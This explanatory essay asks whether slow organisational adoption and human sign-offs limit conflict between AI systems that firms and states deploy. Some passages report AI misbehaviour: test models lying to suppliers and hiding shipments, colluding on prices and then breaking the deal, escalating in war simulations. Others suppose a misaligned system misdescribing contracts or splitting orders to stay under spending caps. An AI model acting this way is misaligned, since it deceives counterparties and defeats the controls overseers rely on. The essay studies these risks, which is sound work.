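# Does slow adoption by firms and states limit conflict between the AI systems they use?

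## What would it mean for organisations to slow a conflict between AI systems?

Companies, ministries and armed forces increasingly use AI systems that act as well as advise. Some set prices or order goods, and others negotiate with suppliers or recommend moves to military commanders. These systems have little power of their own and depend on the money, contracts, staff and equipment of the organisations that run them. They can use these resources only after people in the organisation have bought the system, decided what it may do and connected it to their data. This may limit how fast AI systems could come into conflict. If they can act against one another only through organisations, and organisations are slow, people may have time to notice and step in.

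Suppose two wholesalers of restaurant equipment, Alder and Birch, compete for the same customers, and each wants an AI system to set its prices, place its orders and draft its contracts. Alder's system might work out on its first morning that Birch buys all its ovens from one maker, and that an exclusive contract with that maker would leave Birch with no ovens to sell. It can't act on this until Alder's finance department signs the licence, security staff clear the software, someone decides how large an order the system may place, and engineers link it to the stock ledger. If Alder's rules require a manager to sign every contract, the draft then has to wait for a signature. Birch's system might have a good reply, but it has to go through the same steps at Birch. The two systems could plan a year of moves and counter-moves in an afternoon, but only the moves that the two firms let through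 would reach the market.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. In July, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) that AI agents were negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals, while the companies using them were still working out how much authority to give them. Agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as email or purchasing software. According to the consultancy Deloitte, nearly 40% of business buyers use agents in purchasing, and 24% of suppliers use them in sales. Such use includes comparing prices and reviewing contracts, so a person may still sign the deals.

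### Hosts, adoption and delegation

An *embedded AI system* is one that acts through an organisation's staff, accounts, contracts, software or weapons. Its *host organisation*, or host, is the firm or state body through which it acts. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, gave a small real example in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, but they needed people to restock the machines, which Andon Labs staff could do on request for a fee.

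*Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and the work of putting it to use. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through an economy, a government or the world. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws much the same distinction and predicts that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Diffusion can be slow even when some organisations adopt quickly. It might take twenty years in the wholesale trade, but a contest between Alder and Birch needs only those two to adopt AI, and both might do so quickly.

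*Delegation* means letting an AI system act without a person approving each action. Alder delegates pricing if it lets its system change prices overnight without anyone's approval, even if a manager must still approve every contract.

### What counts as conflict

Embedded AI systems are in conflict when they pursue incompatible goals through their hosts' prices, contracts, lobbying, cyber operations or armed forces. Alder's system might undercut Birch's prices, tie up Birch's supplier with a contract, draft a letter urging a regulator to ban one of Birch's products, or probe Birch's computer network for weaknesses. Between states, the means of conflict range from trade rules to drones. The setting is often *multipolar*, meaning that several AI systems or their hosts hold power and none dominates.

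Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use a wider definition. Among parties whose interests partly overlap, they count as conflict any outcome in which at least one party could have done better without another doing worse. This covers lawsuits, wars and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. It would not obviously cover a price war, because the customers gain much of what the two firms lose. The wider definition suits a question about speed, since a host's permissions and sign-offs hinder harmless moves as well as harmful ones. But it also counts as conflict a good deal of ordinary business that nobody has reason to stop.

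Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Rivera and others in which eight AI agents each ran a simulated nation. All five language models in the test escalated in some form, even when they had peaceful options. The simulated nations had no officials who could delay or refuse an order, so the experiment is evidence of what the models would choose, but hardly any evidence of what a real ministry would let them do.

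Rival systems can also cooperate when they should compete, which Hammond and colleagues call collusion. In practice, collusion and conflict are hard to separate. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a simulated contest between vending businesses in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

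### Faithful systems and misaligned ones

The systems at Alder and Birch might clash just because each does its job. If two hosts want incompatible things, AI systems that serve them faithfully will pursue incompatible things. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each system with its own side does not remove the conflict.

Giving both sides the same idea of fairness does not prevent conflict either. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each hand a negotiation to an AI agent. Both agents may follow a rule that splits the gain from the trade equally and still fail to trade, because each applies the rule to its own estimate of what the goods are worth. In an invented example, an oven costs the seller 400. The seller's agent estimates that it is worth 1,000 to the buyer, so an equal split puts the price at 700. The buyer's agent estimates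 600, which puts the price at 500. If each agent holds to its rule, there is no deal, although a price of 550 would leave both firms better off whichever estimate is right. This is conflict even in the narrower sense, between two obedient systems with the same principles. Developers have also not settled how hard such agents should push. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

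A *misaligned* system pursues ends its developer or user did not intend. At Alder, such a system might use the firm's money and name to steer orders towards a supplier for reasons of its own. The host's controls must then deal with a system that may have reason to describe a contract in a way that gets it signed, whereas a faithful system would have no reason to object to a manager reading the contract first.

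Real behaviour does not always fit clearly into one of the two kinds. In September 2026, Andon Labs described in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* how three new models each ran a simulated vending business with the goal of making as much money as possible. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its own notes. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had plainly made the number up. All three models were pursuing the goal they had been given, but by means that most firms would forbid. A manager reviewing the email to the supplier would have caught the invented prices only by checking them against the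 old invoices.

### From purchase to action

Four steps separate an AI system that could make a move from a host that lets it.

The first stage is *procurement*, in which purchasing staff compare vendors and sign a contract. It takes time because the security and legal reviews tend to start only after the staff have chosen a vendor. In *The 12 to 18 month AI timeline is a procurement artifact*, Maven AGI says firms usually allow twelve to eighteen months from signature to working system, and blames the habit of doing one review after another. Maven AGI is a vendor and has an interest in customers moving faster, but if it is even half right, some of this delay comes from office routine, and a firm in a hurry could cut it.

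In *authorisation*, executives, lawyers and security officers decide what the system may do. This is slow because someone must answer for the losses if they decide badly. Xie's examples of these decisions include a limit on discounts, a ban on using certain data and a cap on spending. Such limits also determine which moves the system can make. If Alder caps orders at £5,000, its system cannot buy up a season's supply of ovens, even if that would be a good idea.

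*Integration* is the work of connecting the system to the organisation's data, tools and routines. Engineers find it slow because the knowledge the system needs is scattered across departments, stored in old formats and restricted by confidentiality rules. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. At four of the companies, experimental systems could do things that people could not yet put into regular use. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with human developers, since "the agents do not have all the information". An organisation may also have to rearrange jobs and procedures around the new system, which can take years, according to Deloitte.

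The last step is *approval of single actions*, in which a manager or reviewer permits or refuses what the system proposes. This takes time because a person has to read and understand the proposal and fit it in among other work. Such approval was common in 2025. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of 86 systems in live or pilot use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found a company under safety regulation that required two people to review each piece of code. They also heard that such checks get harder to keep up as the systems produce more.

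The first three steps make up the *adoption delay*, the time from a capability being available to a host using it. The wait for a person's permission is the *approval delay*. A host goes through most of the adoption delay only once. After Alder has bought, authorised and connected its system, those steps don't slow later contracts unless the system needs new powers. Approval is the only step repeated for every action, and delegation removes it.

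Hosts have some reason to remove the approval step. The Knight First Amendment Institute treats approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight that tends to end in either rubber-stamping or defeat by a less careful competitor. Individual users already seem to be approving fewer actions one by one, although Digital Watch, in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, reported that experienced users who stop approving each step also interrupt more often. The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests why waiting was tolerable in 2025. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond without causing trouble, and about 93% served people rather than other software. Someone preparing an insurance form can wait for a colleague to check it, but Birch may lose money by waiting that long while a rival's system changes prices every few minutes.

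### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that organisations slow conflict between AI systems has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that AI systems can compete only as fast as their host organisations adopt and approve. The weak form is only that these organisations slow some moves for some time.

The weak form is hard to deny, given the findings of Pan and colleagues and of Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, but it is little comfort by itself. It would be true of a firm that held a contract for a month but let prices change every minute, even if the price changes caused all the damage.

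The strong form would be a real safeguard, but its requirements are demanding. AI systems must have no important way to act except through a host organisation. Each host that matters must keep its steps in place even while its rivals are tempted to drop theirs. The people at those steps must also make real decisions, because a manager who signs forty drafts in a morning adds delay but little judgement.

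Another test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, provides some evidence on the first condition. In it, AI systems start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. At the start of December 2026, the fifteen businesses on its scoreboard had made twelve sales in total, and all fifteen were losing money. This fits the view that an AI system without an established host lacks most of what it needs to compete, such as known customers and a reputation. But many new shops run by people also sell almost nothing at first, so the result may have little to do with AI. The same kind of system moves fast and cheaply in simulation, where customers and suppliers are already provided and nobody has to approve anything. Andon Labs ran GPT-6 Sol through a simulated year of trading for about $104 in fees.

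If a conflict between AI systems moves slowly enough for people to follow, they may be able to stop it. A bad situation is *recoverable* if people can still notice it, stop it and reverse it, and each of those takes time. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour, which left no time for anyone to weigh individual trades. Automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far, restoring a pause that traders had removed.

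A delay helps only those who know that a decision is pending. If Alder's manager leaves the oven contract in the inbox for a month, Alder has a month to reconsider it. Birch could use that month to find a second supplier, and a competition authority could use it to ask questions, but neither can see that the contract is waiting.

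## What does the "AI as normal technology" view say about competition?

The best-known argument that organisations will hold AI to a human pace is "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed daily life, but in ways that people and institutions had some say in. The paper mostly covers jobs, accidents and regulation. It spends a few pages on competition and does not separately discuss conflict between AI systems, so readers have to infer what it implies about such conflict.

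### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor split the path from laboratory to society into four stages: *invention* of new AI methods, *innovation* that turns those methods into products, adoption, and diffusion. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and people making simple apps with it as an example of early adoption.

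Each stage is slow for different reasons. Inventors have had to wait for better hardware, and they tend to concentrate on popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. Products take time because developers must test them in settings where mistakes have real consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than twenty years because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every sector and sometimes in every firm. Adoption then takes time because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Diffusion is even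 slower because organisations may have to rearrange jobs and premises around a technology, as factories did for electricity.

The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are hard to test. For example, the hospital software firm Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the firm's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from cases doctors were already treating.

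"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, however fast the underlying methods improve. This fits Alder and Birch, the two rival wholesalers, reasonably well. But the strictest limits on deployment protect people such as patients and defendants, and they are unlikely to apply to a system that sets oven prices. No single price change endangers anyone, though a year of them might put Birch out of business.

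### Speed and business sense

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster than people, and that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They think this advantage matters in few real tasks, because most work doesn't require rapid calculation or quick reactions. When a task does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Alder's system could not persuade an oven maker to sign a ruinous contract, however long it had to prepare.

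A reactor is a poor model for competition, though, because physics determines how quickly its controls must respond, whereas the speed a firm needs in a market depends on its competitors. Alder can change its prices weekly as long as everyone else does the same. Once Birch changes its prices every few minutes, Alder is too slow, although nothing about ovens has changed. Competition has already sped up share trading in this way, and "AI as Normal Technology" itself cites the Flash Crash of 2010. The number of tasks that need superhuman speed may therefore grow as more firms adopt AI.

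"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that firms will control AI out of self-interest, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Managers will be tempted to let AI carry out larger jobs from start to finish, but they would then see less of what it was doing, and the paper predicts that the added risk will deter them. People's jobs would shift towards specifying tasks and checking results.

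This is plausible for errors that harm the firm itself. If Alder's system ordered 400 ovens instead of 40, Alder would probably switch it off the same day. But Alder would have no such reason to switch off a system that tied up Birch's only supplier, because Alder would count that as a success. The incentive therefore does little to prevent conflicts in which both systems do what their hosts want.

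Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list some exceptions. The rewards of AI might be so large that firms race despite the risk. A very powerful company might do enormous damage before its losses forced it to stop. Even an obscure company might lose control of a system that then copied itself elsewhere.

### Races between firms

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about competition to deploy AI than about competition to develop AI methods. They use "arms race" to mean companies, governments or armed forces deploying increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight. The danger is that safer competitors lose to riskier ones.

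Firms have raced to cut corners on safety many times, including American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and clothing manufacturers. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that this happened because others bore the consequences. Customers could not judge how safe a product was and workers could not judge how safe a workplace was, so a careful firm spent more and gained little. Regulators can end such races by making firms bear the consequences themselves, through inspections, liability for damage, or labels that tell customers what they are buying. The paper predicts that AI races will differ from sector to sector and recommends separate rules for each.

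"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as its main modern example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, while Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. The paper attributes success here partly to safety. That may be right, but four companies are a small sample. Cruise also fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the example supports regulation at least as much as it supports leaving safety to the market.

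They admit that social media went differently. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on algorithmic recommendations, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the harm that critics attribute to such feeds. One reason is that people can usually tell when a vehicle's failure has caused an accident, but researchers still disagree about the effects of recommendation algorithms. Rivalry between embedded AI systems would probably be closer to the social media case. If Birch closes after a year of lost suppliers and shrinking margins, it will be hard to tell how much Alder's AI system contributed and how much was bad luck.

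The definition of an arms race also omits deliberate harm. It covers accidents caused by AI that firms control too loosely, but Alder and Birch could both supervise their systems closely and still use them to ruin each other. Safety inspections would not prevent that, though competition law might if an authority found out in time. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that very rapid adoption could leave regulators unable to step in until it is too late, and they call the rate of adoption a key measure to watch.

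### Races between states

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have no obvious reason to race each other towards lax AI rules, because if a country lets its hospitals and utilities adopt AI carelessly, most of the harm falls on its own people. They compare this with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose local dangers provoked a strong public backlash in many places. They allow that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this.

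This reasoning covers only accidents. "AI as Normal Technology" treats cyberattacks on foreign countries separately, as misuse, and leaves out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. The reasoning therefore omits most of what people usually mean by conflict between states. It still applies to trade policy, industrial subsidies and the civilian work of government, and it may well be right about them.

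The argument also reverses for weapons. An army buys weapons to harm an enemy, so a careless army may gain an advantage while people elsewhere suffer much of the harm. "AI as Normal Technology" itself counts nuclear weapons among the things that states did race to build. The paper declines to judge the military case, so anyone who argues that slow adoption will limit conflict between armies' AI systems is extending its view. The extension may be sound, but it needs evidence about armies.

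### Oversight without a signature for every action

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about approving every action fit poorly with the rest of their essay. They expect such approval to end in rubber-stamping or defeat by a less safe competitor, because it gives up much of the benefit of automation. If they are right, most hosts will lose the only part of the delay that recurs with every action. A careful firm losing to a less safe one is also what they mean by an arms race. They present this loss as one of two usual outcomes of approving every action, but their discussion of races treats it as a familiar problem that regulators know how to handle. They could answer that firms don't really face this choice because less burdensome forms of oversight are enough, but that depends on what those forms can do.

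Most of these controls let people watch or interrupt a contest between AI systems, but few slow it down. *Auditing* means assessing a system before deployment, periodically afterwards, or both. An audit before deployment delays adoption further, but the system runs at full speed between audits. *Monitoring* means watching a system as it works, so that a person can step in if it behaves unexpectedly. It adds no delay until something looks wrong, which may never happen if two systems are fighting a price war as instructed.

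Circuit breakers, like those that halt share trading, act only after some measure has passed its limit, which can be late. Suppose the systems at Alder and Birch take turns undercutting each other by 1%, with one cut a minute and Alder going first. If Alder's breaker is set to trip when its price has fallen by more than 20%, it trips on the 23rd cut, less than half an hour after the start. Twelve of those cuts are Alder's. If a manager had to approve each of them and approved two a day, they would take six working days.

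The breaker also stops only Alder. Birch can keep selling at the lower price, which gives Alder a reason to loosen the limit or switch the breaker off. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because they can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody has that power over the wholesale price of ovens.

Other tools in the essay restrict what a system can do. Under *least privilege*, a principle from computer security, a system can access only the resources its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have the system refer uncertain and risky decisions to a person. These referrals bring back the approval delay for selected actions, so they come closest of these tools to slowing a contest when it matters. But they depend on the system referring the right decisions. A misaligned system might have reason not to, and a faithful one might not recognise that a routine order will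 ruin a competitor.

### Two observations to check

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. They also saw no rush by the United States or China to adopt AI haphazardly, since talk of a race between them was mostly about building models.

Later evidence could overturn either remark. The remark about consequential tasks would no longer hold if firms handed loan decisions or large purchases to AI within months of its being able to make them, with no law requiring them to wait. The remark about states would no longer hold if ministries skipped their usual tests to keep up with a foreign government. There is some room for argument about whether such evidence counts, because people disagree about which tasks are consequential and whether a quick purchase is haphazard. "AI as Normal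 Technology" sets military AI aside, so a rush by armed forces to adopt AI would not strictly contradict it, although it would matter much more for conflict.

### Attackers and organisational delay

A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute, made clear how much of their case rests on slow adoption. It answered an essay published the same month by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which asked whether AI was normal at all. Thompson agreed that AI's effects on jobs would be slow but thought its risks might justify extraordinary measures by governments, such as restricting what AI companies may sell.

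"AI as Normal Technology" forecasts slow effects on jobs based on the speed of diffusion, but its view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society can withstand attacks. Slow diffusion gives little protection from misuse because, according to the paper, an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption in offices is therefore not evidence that attacks will come slowly. The same distinction applies to a single host's choices. Alder's system may need a manager's signature to buy ovens, but perhaps only an internet connection to probe Birch's network.

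Slow adoption can help attackers, because a hospital or school isn't protected until it buys and installs defences. The Knight Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" counts both among the places at real risk, along with power grids and small government agencies. Its outlook is still fairly hopeful, because automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became core tools of defence even though anyone could download them. The essay concedes that the early internet years were rough, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. It recommends working on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, because it estimates that restricting access to powerful models would gain a few months at most. It also argues that the US government has done little about resilience so far, so its hopeful outlook depends on institutions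 it describes as slow.

### The critics and the authors' replies

The most basic objection is that the speed limits may no longer hold once AI is much better. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues dispute that diffusion will be slow, but their main disagreement is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does AI research to create better AI. They expect this to begin within two to ten years and eventually produce models so capable that present arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant.

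Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) respond to this kind of objection in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is partly a recommendation, since they write that the limits "are (and should be)" external. Narayanan was more cautious in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He called the framework correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of a possible cause. The guide had included self-improvement among the developments that the framework could handle.

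Both sides may be right about different parts of the delay. Alder's rule that a manager must sign every contract would still apply however capable its system became. But integration is partly skilled work, such as converting old records and writing software to link the stock ledger, and a much more capable system might do that in days. Better AI would therefore shorten delays caused by a shortage of labour, while delays caused by a need for permission would last as long as people kept requiring it.

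*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, overlaps heavily with Alexander's critique, as its author acknowledges, but draws on another year of evidence. The author also suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting that too. This may be why some readers like the essay, but it has no bearing on whether firms adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the comforting reading, warning in their guide that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. As an example, they cite the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some people, which surprised most observers.

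Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research. The forecasters still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual economic growth. But both sides accepted that nobody has solved alignment and that safety can't rest on training alone. They wanted independent audits, no unmonitored self-improvement, and people to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. The last recommendation bears most directly on competition, since it would hardly be necessary if organisations' ordinary caution reliably kept AI out of such positions.

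In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research group called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities will. They now plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written, but this result doesn't show what later models will do within Alexander's ten years.

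However, "AI as Normal Technology" does not favor preserving every delay. It argues that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake impedes progress. For example, clinical trials take years and hold up new drugs that AI might help discover. The paper favors investigating whether drug testing can be made faster without losing its purpose. A firm could reasonably ask the same about requiring managers' signatures. It would probably consider how much the signatures hold it back and give little weight to any protection they offer its rivals.

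## How do adoption and approval set the pace of a contest?

A long procurement and a manager's signature both delay Alder's AI system, but at different stages. Because a host goes through most of the adoption delay only once, that delay determines when a contest can start and which models take part. The approval delay recurs, so it determines how fast the contest runs after that. One delay can be long and the other short. A hospital might buy a system within a month and then have a doctor check everything it proposes, while an army might test a missile-defence system for ten years and then let it fire on its own.

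If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly and will eventually stop requiring approval for every action, contests between the AI systems embedded in them would start late but move quickly once they began.

### Before the contest starts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alder needs six months for procurement, three for authorisation and nine for integration, or eighteen months in all. Developers release a better model every four months, and Alder picks the newest one on the first day. Four newer models come out before its system goes live, in months 4, 8, 12 and 16. If Alder starts looking for a replacement only on the day the system goes live, that system will be eight models behind just before the replacement is ready.

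This lag helps safety somewhat, because outsiders have had more than a year to learn what Alder's model can do and how it fails. But the lag does not by itself make Alder upgrade less often. If Alder began a new purchase every four months and let the purchases overlap, it would always be about four generations behind and would still get a better model every four months, as often as the developers release one.

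If a firm rents its model over the internet, the vendor may be able to supply a new one under the existing contract and through the same connection. Alder might then need only a month of tests, so it would be one generation behind for one month in every four and up to date the rest of the time. Some hosts are aiming for a delay this short, including the Pentagon, which wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

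The pace depends partly on what the host authorised. If Alder's security officer approved one particular model, the officer has to decide again at each upgrade. If the officer approved "the pricing assistant", that approval in effect also covers later models that nobody has seen. The £5,000 limit on orders would still apply to them, but a better model might find ways to do more damage within that limit.

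### Before each action

For the approval delay, let *m* be the time the machine needs for an action, *h* the time an action waits for a person's approval, and *d* the delegated share, meaning the fraction of actions that need no individual approval. Only the remaining fraction, 1 − *d*, has to wait, so

average time per action = *m* + (1 − *d*)*h*.

If the machine needs 1 minute and approval takes 240 minutes (again invented numbers), the averages are as follows.

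| Delegated share *d* | Average minutes per action | Actions in 24 hours, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 241 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 58 |
| 0.99 | 3.4 | 424 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,440 |

While people approve everything, faster AI barely changes the pace of a contest. A model that needs half a minute instead of a minute would bring the average down from 241 minutes to 240.5. With full delegation, the same improvement would double the pace. Progress in AI therefore speeds up a contest mostly after hosts have delegated. A firm that has seen no harm from faster models under close approval has learned little about what they would do without that approval.

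The average also doesn't show which actions still wait. At *d* = 0.99, the average is 3.4 minutes, but ninety-nine out of a hundred actions take one minute and the other takes 241. If that one is the exclusive contract with the oven maker, the limit still applies where it matters most, even though the system looks almost entirely autonomous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across several organisations, recommends this kind of division. Automatic rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, but people should still review those that are irreversible, high-impact or unlike anything the system has done before.

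It is hard to tell the two kinds of action apart beforehand. Hosts tend to sort actions by what they can measure, such as the size of an order, which may have little to do with harm to anyone else. A rule would let through a 1% price cut because it is small and reversible, but several hundred such cuts make a price war. A misaligned system could also split a £50,000 order into ten orders of £5,000, each within its limit. So a host can delegate a high share of its actions and still have a real safeguard, but only if it has sorted them well, which *d* does not measure.

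### The reviewer's queue

The formula treats the system as idle while a draft waits, but Alder's system could prepare the next ten contracts in the meantime. The limit is then how many drafts the manager can review, and *h* is no longer fixed.

In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and a single reviewer can handle an average of μ an hour. If review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. Suppose the manager can handle ten requests an hour, at an average of six minutes each. With nine requests an hour, the average request takes one hour, including 54 minutes of waiting. With 9.9 requests an hour, it takes ten hours. A 10% increase in requests makes the delay ten times as long and increases the average backlog from nine requests to 99. At ten requests an hour, the average backlog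 keeps growing indefinitely. Delays build up because requests come in bunches. A manager can't use a quiet quarter of an hour to review drafts that haven't arrived yet, and a manager who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog later.

The wait gets longer still when some reviews take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

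average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *s*.

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing, *s* is the average length of a review, and *c*² measures how much reviews vary in length (their variance divided by the square of the average). For Alder's manager at nine requests an hour, ρ is 0.9, *s* is six minutes and *c*² is 1, so the wait is again 54 minutes. If most drafts need only a glance but a few take an afternoon, *c*² might be 4, and the wait rises to 135 minutes even though the manager does no more work in total.

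All this makes blanket permission attractive. In the simple model, a four-hour delay means the manager gets 9.75 requests an hour. If Alder delegates one in ten, for example all price changes below 5%, the manager gets about 8.8 an hour and the delay falls to 49 minutes. If *h* were fixed, the average time per action would fall only from 241 minutes to 217. Because the queue also shrinks, it falls to about 45. Alder gets this relief immediately, without hiring a second manager. The relief may not last, since the system can respond to a shorter queue by proposing more actions. The manager will then face the same choice again, with a precedent for saying yes.

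Managers who keep the approval step may still weaken it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an AI system drafts work quickly, a person checks it, and some of the errors that get past the check come back later as extra work for the same team. When the queue is long, every minute spent on one draft holds up all the others, so the reviewer's best policy is to let more drafts through unread and to spend less time on the risky ones. This mathematical result assumes a sensible reviewer, not a lazy one or one who trusts the machine too much. When the errors harm a rival, reviewers may check even less than the model predicts. The model's reviewers have a reason to check because escaped errors return to them, whereas the damage that Alder's contract does to Birch never returns to Alder's queue.

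There are other ways to deal with an overload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each reviewer's load. When requests exceed the limit, the host must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also suggests slipping known errors into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total time an institution's reviewers spend on review, for instance at 100 hours a week, so that they never have to hurry. Either rule would keep approval meaningful but would hold back the AI system when it is busiest, which in a contest is probably when the host most wants it to act.

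### Equal and unequal delays

If Alder and Birch both take eighteen months to adopt AI systems, their contest starts eighteen months later than it could have, and neither has a lead. The delay won't necessarily make the contest gentler, but it gives others time to prepare. The oven maker might learn to be wary of exclusive contracts, and a competition authority might hire staff who understand the systems.

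If Alder needs six months to put its system into use and Birch needs eighteen, Alder's system competes only with people for a year. In that year Alder could sign up the oven maker, and Birch would have no ovens to sell by the time its own system went live. Slow adoption would have protected nobody, and Birch would have lost the ovens because of its own delay.

Equal approval delays postpone a contest and also slow every exchange of moves in it. Unequal delays can let one side move far more often than the other. With the numbers above, if Alder delegates 99% of actions and Birch delegates none, Alder makes about 71 moves for each of Birch's. While Birch's manager is reviewing a reply to one of Alder's prices, Alder could already have changed that price dozens of times. Birch then has a strong reason to delegate as well, and once it does, the two delays are equal again but far shorter. The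 strength of that reason depends on the kind of move. In a price war each extra move may help, but a second exclusive contract with the same oven maker is worth nothing, so when firms compete for such a contract, signing first matters more than making many moves per day.

### Petrol stations that stopped asking

Firms have used pricing software for years and often let it act alone, so it allows a test of some of this. The best-known study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines how such software affected margins at German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. A station's margin is the gap between what it charges for fuel and what it pays. German law requires stations to report every price change in real time, so the researchers had detailed price records for every station in the country.

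The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain the method in a summary of the same name, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). For each station, the team found the week when each of four measures changed most sharply: how often the station changed prices, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

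Stations that adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that pays for the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whoever runs them. The method would give wrong results if head offices had also made other changes to their pricing policy that summer, and nobody outside the companies can rule this out.

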